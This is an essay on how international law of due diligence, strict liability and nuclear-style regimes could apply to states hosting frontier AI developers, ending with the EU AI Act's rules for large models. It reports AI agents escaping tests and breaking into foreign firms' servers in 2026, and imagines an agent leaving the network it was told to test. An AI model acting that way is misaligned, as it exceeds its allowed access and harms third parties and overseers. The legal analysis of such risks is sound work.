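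The best reason for a common minimum standard is that victims suffer the same loss whether the company's host country is rich or poor. Lower standards in some countries would also attract the companies most eager to avoid regulation, so the riskiest work would go where supervision is weakest. An AI developer can move more easily than a mine because it can set up a subsidiary and rent computing power abroad.

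There is also a good case for holding states to different standards. A rule does little good if poor states cannot afford to follow it, and if all states must agree on a single standard, they may choose one low enough for the least capable. And it seems unfair to ask the same of countries that contributed little to the problem. The Court accepted that a failure to take preventive measures may not be a lack of diligence if a state cannot obtain the relevant science or act on it properly (paragraph 283). But limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption (paragraph 292).

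Part of the disagreement arises because a country cannot simply stop emitting greenhouse gases but can decline to sponsor a mining company it is unable to supervise. Hosting a frontier AI developer is more like sponsoring a mining company, so every state that hosts a developer should have to meet the same minimum standard, including having the power to inspect the developer's work and stop it. A country whose residents only download a foreign model has not made that choice and could fairly claim a lower standard.

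Poor countries might object that this minimum would keep the AI industry in rich ones. The Chamber faced a similar worry about mining. It answered that developing states should receive assistance and training (paragraph 163) rather than a lower standard.

### What the elements would look at in a frontier model

The three opinions concern the environment, so whether the duty also covers harm done through computers is a separate question. The International Law Commission's current work on due diligence may help answer it. If the duty applies, a court could use most of the same elements for AI, such as the downloadable model described earlier, which poses a risk to water plants and a remote risk of helping someone make a pathogen.

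**Severity.** For the water plants, a court would look at how many run vulnerable software, how many people they serve and how quickly their owners can make repairs. For the pathogen, it would have to weigh a small probability against a very large number of deaths. The developer might argue that similar models are already available and that one more adds little. This is relevant but not a complete answer, because the Court expects states to consider the cumulative effects of activities under their jurisdiction, even if each would be insignificant alone (paragraph 276).

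The available science would include the developer's tests, tests by outsiders and reports of attacks with earlier models. Because a state must actively look for information, it could not simply accept the developer's summary if it was able to run its own tests. A court would also ask what protective tools were available at the time and what they cost. A standard based on this evidence could change between two versions of the same model.

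In climate cases, a state that fully complies with the climate treaties has probably met most of its customary duty. A state that is outside the treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way must prove that its policies are adequate (paragraphs 314 and 315). No AI treaty offers a comparable benchmark, so a court would have to rely on technical standards, other countries' rules and perhaps developers' published safety policies. The developers' policies are weaker evidence of what care requires, because developers have an interest in keeping their own requirements manageable.

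To assess a state's capability, a court would ask whether the government has, or could hire, people who can test the model and understand the results. A country that only hosts a foreign company's data centre might have few people with these skills, but it could ask for help or refuse permission until it had such people.

**Precaution** would matter most for the pathogen. If the model had correctly explained several difficult steps in making one, the state could not ignore the result just because nobody had shown that a user could complete the rest. It might require further tests, or require the developer to offer the model only on its own servers for some months before releasing the weights.

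### The objection that AI has no scientific consensus

The climate opinions rest on unusually firm science. The Court set a general and stringent standard partly because it considered the character of the risk to the climate "indisputably established" (paragraph 137). It relied on evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. It also held that the standard is more demanding where generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable (paragraph 283).

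A state that hosts an AI developer could accept a duty of ordinary diligence but deny that the stringent standard applies. It could point out that experts disagree about whether a model could cause a catastrophe at all, and that much of the evidence about a new model is recent and comes from its developer.

In 2011 the Chamber held that, under the precautionary approach, due diligence applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 131). A state that disregards such indications is in breach. The International Court of Justice agreed (paragraph 294). Uncertainty about AI would therefore not excuse a state that did nothing, especially if it had not tried to reduce the uncertainty.

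But a duty not to ignore a risk is weaker than the stringent standard for climate change. The Rio Declaration refers to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. Independent testing and a delay before the release of the weights could count as such measures. A ban on all large models would be much harder to justify from a faint indication of risk. Restrictions can also do harm, since the owners of water plants could use the same model to find and repair faults in their systems.

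The objection is also stronger for some risks than for others. If tests show that the model can break into a common type of control software, other experts can repeat them and see the danger without agreeing about the future of AI. The seriousness and probability of the harm could then be enough to justify a demanding standard. For the pathogen risk, the argument depends much more on precaution, and a claimant would have to show what made the risk plausible when the state allowed the release.

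## Cyber operations: does the duty cover digital harm?

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but it sued Albania, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. The Court relied on a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This duty is not limited to environmental harm, and lawyers who want to hold a state to account for hackers on its territory usually start from it.

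UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

Albania denied knowing about the mines. The Court would not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil, so the Court let it rely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and the Court's naval experts found that lookouts on the shore would have noticed anyone laying mines there, so the Court concluded that Albania must have known. The Court readily found that the second condition was met too, because even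 if somebody had laid the mines only the night before, the Albanian authorities could have warned the ships, and they did nothing.

The Court reasoned similarly in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. As UNIDIR recounts, the Court found Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and its staff, because Iran knew what was happening and had the capacity to act.

### The UN norm and the Tallinn rules

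Governments have been cautious about extending this duty to digital harm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs" (information and communications technologies). The group called this a voluntary norm, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

A second group explained the norm in 2021. According to UNIDIR, the norm covers wrongful acts by private persons as well as by other states. A state has the necessary knowledge if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" that someone is carrying out such an act from or through its territory. The state should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity. It does not have to monitor all computer activity in the country.

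Suppose criminals rent a server in Portugal and use it to shut down hospitals in Chile. The norm doesn't require Portugal to search every server in advance. Once Chilean officials send the server's address with some evidence, the Portuguese police should investigate and, if the evidence is sound, get the hosting company to disconnect the machine. The experts added that such a notice does not by itself make the notified state responsible for the attack.

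The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) goes further than the UN experts by presenting due diligence as existing law. It was written by international lawyers whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought together, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so their rules do not bind states. Under rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or computer systems under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations.

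Under the Tallinn Manual, serious interference with essential services could breach the duty even without physical damage. A claimant would therefore avoid the argument about physical consequences that arises under the 2001 articles on prevention. A state could also be in breach if it should have known of the operation but did not.

But they rejected a general duty to prevent future attacks, for example by making the country's networks more secure. Rule 7 applies to an operation that is under way or that somebody has taken concrete steps to carry out. The UN norm has the same limit, since it refers to an act that someone is already committing. Under the environmental rules, by contrast, a state has to assess and authorise a risky activity before it begins. This difference is critical for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because a state duty that starts only when an attack does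 comes too late to affect the release.

### Whether the duty is binding

According to UNIDIR, states still disagree about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, the conduct it requires, the knowledge that triggers it, and how serious the harm must be.

Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, argue that a patchwork of binding duties already applies to cyberspace, so nobody needs to find a special rule for it. These duties include the Corfu Channel duty, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, the duty to protect people under human rights law, and several duties in armed conflict. None of them depends on a particular technology, so a claimant need not show separate state practice for computers.

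Neil McDonald (2019), in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law*, denies that states have a general duty of due diligence. He sees due diligence as a measure of how hard a state must try to meet some other obligation, so a claimant must first identify that obligation and show that it covers the harm. Later critics add that too few states have behaved as if they were bound. A customary rule requires a general practice that states follow because they consider it law, and governments seldom accuse each other of breaching due diligence in cyberspace.

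The Netherlands and Japan have stated publicly that the duty is binding in cyberspace, while Israel, New Zealand and Britain doubt that a customary rule has formed. Britain points out that states called the norm non-binding, which suggests that they did not think the law already required it. A counterargument is that a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding duty on the same subject, as the 2021 experts acknowledged about their norms in general.

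Other states clearly want due diligence discussed, but this is weaker evidence because a government can want a paragraph on the subject without accepting that it is already bound. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* records that all EU members support a declaration on international law in cyberspace that includes due diligence. Digital Watch also reports that, at the end of a five-year round of UN talks, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence.

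CircleID's opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* treats the duty as settled law but says it "has never been applied". Its example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020. Their locations are well known, and some local authorities protect them. A sceptic could use the same example to argue that governments don't consider the duty binding, since otherwise some of them would probably have invoked it against such an open abuse. But governments may have other reasons for not invoking it. Few courts would have jurisdiction, and a government that wants its citizens back from a compound may get further with police cooperation than with a legal claim.

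When the harm is serious, Coco and Dias have the better argument. The Court stated the Corfu Channel duty in terms that cover acts of any kind, and it would be odd if a state had to warn ships about mines but could keep quiet about software that was about to stop a hospital's ventilators. The Corfu Channel duty could also be the obligation that McDonald asks a claimant to identify. His argument is stronger when the harm is slight or purely commercial, because the claimant may not be able to name a right of its own that the act infringed.

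A treaty could settle the matter, but states are far from agreeing on one. In October 2026 Russia proposed a UN resolution in favour of a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. France strongly opposed it, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported.

### The International Law Commission's new topic

The International Law Commission may clarify the law sooner. In 2025 it took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed one of its members, the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings, as special rapporteur. In her proposal for the topic, *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), she had traced the concept to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviewed material from the nineteenth century to the present. UNIDIR notes that she acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence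 is unclear. She proposed to look for elements common to all fields, potentially including cyberspace.

The description of her lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast presents much the same choice as the scholars' dispute. Either the International Court of Justice has allowed for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or due diligence remains a standard attached to other duties.

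When the Commission debated the report in July 2026, members discussed how far environmental law should serve as the model, since environmental and climate law have the most detailed practice. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, advised his fellow members first to compare fields and periods and find out which elements are common to all. Otherwise they might carry rules over to general international law "only through distortion". This comparison is hard to make. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, set out to learn whether different fields share an understanding of due diligence, but according to Oyarzábal, the International Law Association discontinued their group because it lacked a workable method.

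He also suggested that the foundation for the other rules be a broad rule that a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control. Environmental law would add its own duty of prevention, with a threshold of significant harm and a required impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that duty. If the Commission adopted this arrangement, a state would not automatically have to assess an AI model's effects abroad or notify other governments before a release. A claimant would have to show that the broad rule required these steps in the circumstances.

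Oyarzábal recalls that several states in the climate proceedings argued that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. A duty that wide would cover minor intrusions as well as disasters, so many governments would probably resist it.

The case against copying environmental law is strong for ordinary hacking, but the main reasons for rejecting a duty to monitor have little force for frontier AI developers. Hackers hide, move between countries and don't apply for permits, so a government that tried to find them all in advance would have to watch everyone's communications. A frontier developer is much more like the owner of a smelter. It is a known company with a large workforce and enormous computing needs. There are only a few such companies, and a government could inspect them all without reading anyone's email. A duty to assess their models before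 release would therefore be much less intrusive than general surveillance of the internet.

The UN General Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee), where governments comment on the Commission's work, discussed it in October. The committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* lists four meetings between 26 and 28 October 2026. Ridings, in *International Law Commission*, mentions that states have been asked for examples of their practice, to help her develop a second report. Those examples could affect the dispute about binding force, because the critics' main complaint is a lack of state practice.

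### When a company's agent breaks in

Suppose a company in one country tests an AI agent by giving it a task, and the agent breaks into a firm's servers in another country, as agents did in 2026. The UN norm applies only to internationally wrongful acts, and the acts of a private company or its agent are not normally acts of a state. Read literally, the norm would not cover the break-in.

The 2021 experts cannot have meant to exclude private actors, because they referred to private persons who commit internationally wrongful acts. The Tallinn Manual offers a way to apply that wording, by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. Shutting down a water plant would almost certainly have been unlawful, so if the agent did this, its home state would have to help stop it.

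The answer is much less clear if the agent only copied files from a private firm. States spy on each other constantly, and they disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without causing damage violates sovereignty. Britain denies that a separate rule of sovereignty applies in cyberspace. International law also forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs, but intervention involves coercion, and an agent that is trying to finish a test isn't coercing a government. Any claim against the United States over the 2026 break-ins would face these difficulties.

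Under the Corfu Channel duty, a claimant state need not prove that the harmful act was attributable to any state, because the Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines. The claimant must still show an act contrary to its own rights, and a loss to one of its companies may not be enough.

The duty to prevent transboundary harm may fit better. It does not require anyone to have acted unlawfully; the smelter at Trail, for example, was a legitimate business. Damage that an AI agent causes while doing something its developer never intended resembles an industrial accident more than an attack. The claimant would need to show significant harm and persuade a court that the duty covers harm through computers, a question the 2025 climate opinion did not decide.

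Coco and Dias extend their approach to AI in *Handle with Care*, a chapter on states' due diligence obligations in the use of the technology. A patchwork of duties is attractive because a claimant can plead several at once. An AI agent that contaminated a city's water would engage at least three of these duties, but one that copied a customer list might engage none.

### What a government ought to have known

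Proving what a government knew would also be difficult. It could say that it knew a company was developing agents but did not know that one of them was breaking into a foreign network. Under the 2021 explanation, this might be a good defence until somebody notified the government of the intrusion.

Oyarzábal favours a more demanding approach. He points out that due diligence has historically required states to identify risks with the vigilance of a good government, as well as respond to risks they have been told about. In his view, the more technologically capable a state is, the more it should know. A country with a public institute that tests frontier models would therefore struggle to claim that it didn't know what those models can do.

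An "ought to have known" standard also removes an incentive for governments to avoid testing. If only actual knowledge counted, a government that tested its developers' models would take on duties that a government with no testers could avoid. Under this standard, a government that does not test is still judged by what a reasonable inspection would have revealed. Oyarzábal adds that international cooperation may be necessary where a state cannot meet the standard alone.

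Developers publish a good deal of evidence about their own models, and officials in the home state can read it as easily as anyone else. If a company reports that in three out of a hundred trials its new agent left the network it had been told to test, officials learn that the agent might break into something, but not that it is breaking into a particular firm today.

An evaluation report is probably not enough to show knowledge under the UN norm, because the state must be aware of an act that someone is carrying out. The duty of prevention requires only that the state knew or should have known of a risk, and the report could be strong evidence of that. UNIDIR's general account of due diligence also includes a state that can "anticipate" the risk. Whether an evaluation is enough to show knowledge therefore depends mostly on which duty the claimant relies on.

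The Corfu Channel case lies in between. Albania must have known about a specific danger in a specific place, though it did not know which ship would hit a mine. The company's report would be closer to what Albania knew if it described the same agent, in the same kind of test, with a working internet connection. A general warning that models are getting better at hacking would be much further from it. Evidence that outside testers had confirmed would also count for more than a company's estimate, which officials might reasonably have doubted.

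An earlier incident is better evidence than either. Once an AI agent has escaped a test and broken into a foreign firm, the agent's home state can hardly claim that a second break-in under similar conditions was unforeseeable. Its officials would have to show what they did in the meantime, such as asking whether the developer had disconnected its tests from outside networks. An affected government can easily strengthen its position by sending the home state a notice that names the developer and the system and describes what happened. The notice proves that the home state knew about the incident and sets the date from which a court can examine that state's response.

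Besides knowledge, Corfu Channel requires the claimant to show that the state could have acted. This should be fairly easy to show for tests inside a company, because officials can order the company to stop. They can do much less about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, though they could still warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

### The argument from the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue instead from human rights law. They start from warnings by many AI experts that the chance of AI causing human extinction is more than trivial. States must take positive steps to protect the right to life. Reading this duty together with the precautionary principle, the three conclude that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI to reduce this risk.

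A claimant using this argument would not need to show an internationally wrongful act or a violation of sovereignty. The duty to protect life covers threats from private persons and companies, so it would not matter that the developer was a private business.

The human rights argument is usually weakest on territory, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, and a patient in a foreign hospital is in neither. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life abroad. Oyarzábal likewise observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to prevent violations by businesses in other countries. The United States, however, has long denied that the treaty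 applies outside its own territory.

The objection hardly matters for extinction, since the home state's own residents would die too. A government that took adequate steps to protect them from that risk would also protect everyone else. But the argument then depends on how foreseeable extinction is, which experts dispute, and the claimant would have to say which measures the duty requires.

In a cyberattack on a foreign hospital, the danger to patients is easy to foresee, and the main dispute would be whether the home state owed them anything under human rights law. A firm that had lost only data or money could not rely on the right to life.

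## Nuclear power after Chernobyl: liability without fault

A developer or a government that owes a duty of care can always argue that it took enough care. The treaties on nuclear accidents rule out that argument by making the operator of a plant strictly liable. The first date from the early 1960s, but the Soviet Union had joined none of them when its reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded in 1986.

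### Late notice and unpaid losses

In the early hours of 26 April, technicians were testing how long the reactor would keep producing electricity after a power cut. According to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*, they had turned off the emergency cooling and bypassed the system that would have shut the reactor down. Two explosions blew the roof off, and the reactor had no containment structure to hold the radiation in. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm. Sweden checked the plant, then found high readings around the country. Moscow announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

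The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe. Italian farmers said in May that they were losing $3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought the damage to its country might run into billions. Malone lists several claims and threatened claims, including Oregon's plan to bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests and an Italian farmer's suit for $730. Britain considered a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then have claimed against it for acid rain. No foreign government obtained compensation.

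Private claimants had to overcome several legal obstacles before any court would consider how the plant had been run. In 1987 a West German resident claimed damages for fallout. The issues in *Garden Contamination Case (2)* (1989) included whether generating nuclear power was a sovereign activity, which could make the Soviet Union immune from the claim, and whether a private person could sue over a foreign government's failure to give warning.

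The Soviet Union itself acknowledged that staff had run the Chernobyl reactor negligently, as Malone notes, so strict liability was not needed to establish fault. Foreign victims lacked a court that could hear their claims and a party with a settled obligation to pay. International lawyers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* saw the Trail and Corfu Channel cases as possible precedents, but thought the chances of recovering damages were slim. Russia signed the Vienna Convention, one of the two main nuclear liability treaties, only in May 1996, according to the environmental organisation Bellona (2005).

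### Notice and peer review

Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. Pemmaraju mentions both as products of Chernobyl. Under the Convention on Early Notification, if an accident releases radiation that could endanger people in another country, a state must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the agency. The other convention sets out how a state can ask for experts and equipment.

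A similar rule for AI would depend on developers noticing their own accidents. The American law professor Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI took nearly a week in July 2026 to realise that it was responsible for a break-in by its agents.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed in 1994, is about prevention. Each member must have a regulator that licenses and inspects plants, separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. About every three years, each government writes a report on how it is meeting its obligations. Other governments read the report and send written questions, perhaps about an old reactor near their border, and the reporting government's officials answer them at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty gives outsiders no power to inspect the plants and sets no penalty for a poor report.

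Peer review puts pressure on governments to fix a weakness because otherwise they must explain it again three years later, in front of other countries' experts. This works best on governments that care what foreign regulators think, and a government can hide a fault by leaving it out of its report. Peer review of frontier AI would be easy to organise, since few states host developers, but rival governments might say very little about their most capable models.

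### How nuclear liability works

Suttenberg (2016) imagines a severe accident at a privately owned French plant that contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. Both countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mainly western Europe. The Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries everywhere and follows much the same plan.

A German farmer who loses her crop would have to prove that radiation from the nuclear plant ruined it, but not that anyone was careless. She would claim against the operator alone, even if the accident began with another company's faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling. It means she doesn't have to work out which supplier was to blame and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same disaster, but it also lets a careless supplier escape liability. Tran (2026) recalls in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that Germany and Austria contested channelling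 when governments drafted the Paris Convention.

The operator must have insurance or some other financial security, so there should be money for the farmer even if the accident ruins the company. Only a French court could hear her claim, because the accident happened in France, and it would have to treat her like a French farmer. She would have thirty years to claim for an injury to her health but generally only ten for damage to property. The operator can be excused if a war causes the accident, but not if a terrorist attack does.

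In return for liability without fault, most countries cap what the operator has to pay. Amendments in force since January 2022 raised the lowest cap the Paris Convention allows to €700 million (OECD, 2021). The old minimum was 5 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about €6 million. A supplementary treaty, the Brussels Convention, adds public money. According to French nuclear operator EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, the state where the plant stands covers losses between €700 million and €1.2 billion. The member states then jointly cover losses from there up to €1.5 billion.

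Countries may demand more from operators, or less where the danger is smaller. Britain is raising its limit in stages from £140 million to €1.2 billion, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's nuclear third party liability regime* (2022), and Germany has no cap. France sets the amount at €70 million for low-risk installations and €80 million for transport, according to a table from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024). The 1997 version of the Vienna Convention sets a minimum of 300 million special drawing rights, a little over $400 million.

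These sums are small compared with the cost of a severe accident. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Japanese state had to finance trillions of yen in compensation, which the plant's operator could not have paid alone.

The liability conventions also don't cover some victims. *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* uses a Chernobyl-type accident as a test case and notes that Austria, which has no nuclear power plants, belongs to none of the conventions. The Paris and Vienna systems were not linked until a joint protocol in 1988. Suttenberg also finds the rules unclear when an accident causes serious environmental damage across a border, as in the Black Forest example.

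### The 2006 principles

Most other dangerous activities have no liability treaty. The International Law Commission wrote eight principles for them as a sequel to its 2001 articles on prevention (Centre for International Law, *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, 2006). Under these principles, each state should make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance and, in appropriate cases, have the industry set up a common fund. If the money runs short, the state of origin should make sure that more is available. Foreign victims should have remedies in that state at least as good as those of local victims, and access to the information they need to make a claim.

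The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) supports liability without fault in its commentary, on the grounds that it would be unjust to make victims prove negligence in a complex technology whose risks the industry "closely guards as a secret". This reasoning applies well to frontier AI, where the developer holds the test results and the logs.

But the principles are not binding, and like the 2001 articles, they cover only harm caused through physical consequences. They provide for "adequate" compensation, which need not be full. The Commission accepts caps on liability but warns that a very low cap could become a licence to injure others. Most liability treaties remove the cap if the operator was at fault, so even under strict liability, the operator's care can affect how much it owes.

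Under the principles, an operator is anyone in command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the operator could be the developer, the customer giving the instructions, or both. If the weights are published, the operator would usually be whoever was running the copy, who may be impossible to find or too poor to pay. A state may make another party liable instead. The Commission explains that the aim is to reach whoever had the most effective control of the risk or is able to pay, so a state could choose the developer.

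### The case for calling frontier AI ultrahazardous

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities that they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was, because some debris may land in the wrong place anyway. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this group. He says developers themselves report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that the safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Under strict liability, a judge would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro would allow victims to recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the user.

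Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, had argued for strict liability before the break-ins. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities and requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

When deciding whether to impose liability without fault, American courts usually ask whether a serious risk of physical harm remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data. His main example is also weaker than it looks, because he says the OpenAI model was tested with few safeguards. Ordinary care might therefore have prevented the break-ins, and a negligence claim might have succeeded. A better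 example would be a model that escaped from a test its developer had run as carefully as anyone knew how.

Very few companies train frontier models or test those models' ability to attack computers. These activities are uncommon even if many people use AI, just as running a reactor is uncommon even though most homes have electricity. This weakens another argument a developer could make, that AI is now as common as driving, which is dangerous but not ultrahazardous in law.

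### What to cover and who should pay

A general-purpose model is harder to classify than a reactor. As Tran points out, one model can produce very different kinds of harm in medicine, finance and public administration. A developer strictly liable for all of them would be insuring its customers against their own mistakes. The nuclear treaties cover only nuclear damage, so a visitor who slips on the stairs at a power station must bring an ordinary claim. An AI law could likewise impose strict liability for a short list of incidents, such as an agent's intrusion into an outside network or help with a biological weapon, and leave the rest to negligence and product liability. The International Law Commission also thought fault was perhaps the better basis for liability when an activity is not dangerous in itself but can still do significant harm. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI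 incident", but these seem easier to manage than strict liability for everything a model does.

Proving causation remains difficult under strict liability. Instruments all over Sweden detected the fallout, but investigators can rarely tell from malicious software which model helped to write it. The developer's logs, if they exist, help only victims who can obtain them. Where several activities caused the harm and nobody can separate their effects, many legal systems let the victim claim the whole loss from any of those responsible. Neither logs nor this rule helps much with slow and scattered harms, such as bias or a decline in the quality of public information, so strict liability is a poor remedy for them.

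Criminal misuse needs its own rule. Several treaties on other hazards excuse an operator who took all appropriate measures if someone else's intentional wrongdoing caused all the damage. An AI law with that exception would exclude many cases in which criminals use a model. The law could reserve the stricter nuclear rule on terrorism for stolen models.

It is also unclear where to channel liability when several companies have worked on a product. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. The local firm is easier to sue but may be unable to pay. The American company could pay, but it may never have seen the chatbot. The sensible division is to make the local firm answer for the medical advice, which it chose to offer, and the American company for dangerous abilities already in the model.

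Insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate, and frontier AI has no long record of accidents. Nuclear insurers had a similar problem in the 1950s. World Nuclear News reports in *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* that Britain's nuclear insurance pool increased its capacity from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion. Tran notes that insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to cover some losses from AI. Reactors change slowly, but an insurer may have to reassess an AI developer with every new model.

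Developers can object that strict liability would deprive the public of useful products. American companies were reluctant to build reactors until a 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, combined private insurance with a government guarantee. But AI companies have invested heavily without that protection. They can also include the cost of accidents in their prices, and if customers won't pay those prices, the product may not be worth the harm it does. This argument is weaker for free models, because the developer cannot recover the cost from the researchers and small firms that benefit.

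A common fund would help victims whose own courts or insurers are weak. Tran describes a no-fault scheme that let people injured by Covid-19 vaccines claim compensation without suing the manufacturer. It covered vaccines distributed through Covax, the international programme that supplied poorer countries. The money for an AI fund could be raised as it is for oil spills, where the shipowner pays up to a limit and a fund financed by companies that receive oil pays further claims. AI developers could contribute in proportion to their revenue or computing power. Tran is more doubtful about using public money, because taxpayers would bear the losses while private companies kept the profits. She proposes no specific design.

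### Losses nobody can pay

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing losses of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is only $5 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $100 million would be well worth its price to society, but the developer would save money by skipping it.

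Weil proposes that courts address this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases. If the same weakness had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident first, a court could add $10 billion to the award for that accident, and the developer would face the full expected loss of $1 billion. But if the chance of a minor accident were only 1 in 100, the court would have to add $100 billion, which this developer could not pay either. The method therefore works only if warning accidents are fairly frequent and judges can estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. It also conflicts with the International Law Commission's view that damages should not punish, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards.

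Strict liability is most useful for losses that a developer and its insurers can cover, such as the cost of restoring a hospital's computers after an agent has broken in. It would also give the developer a reason to take precautions that no court had yet required, and to run fewer dangerous tests, since even a careful test could cost it money.

The victims would still need a court with jurisdiction and a way to collect the award. The Commission also insists that an operator's liability does not release the state from its own duty of prevention. States that require nuclear operators to insure their reactors also license and inspect them, and can shut one down before anyone is hurt. If a model's worst plausible accident would cost more than its developer, the insurers and any common fund could pay, its home state needs a similar power to block its deployment.

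## The European Union's rules for the largest models

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can now have a frontier model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. This power comes from the AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes what a careful developer does at each stage of a model's life.

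### Which developers and which models

Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is (AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes the same point about the code). A developer in San Francisco that sells access to users in Lyon must comply and appoint a representative in the Union to deal with the authorities. In such a case the Union is a likely affected state rather than the state of origin, and it can set conditions because the developer wants its customers.

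The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as Kierans and colleagues explain, a model has systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic calculations), though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass the threshold in about a month.

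A developer knows how much computing power it is using before anyone can test the finished model, which makes computing power a practical trigger for the rules. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model trained by better methods may be just as capable. The Commission can apply the rules to such a model based on other criteria, including its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear under what circumstances the Commission would do so.

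Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

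### The code, step by step

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these four duties into ten commitments. Suppose the developer of the model described earlier, which is good at finding faults in the control software of water plants, has signed the code.

The developer starts by writing a framework for managing the risks of its models. In it, the developer sets the points during training at which it will run quick tests, names who is responsible for what, and estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, send an unredacted copy to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and review it every year, or sooner if something goes wrong.

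Next, the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The developer writes scenarios for each risk, and an attack on water plants would be an obvious one here.

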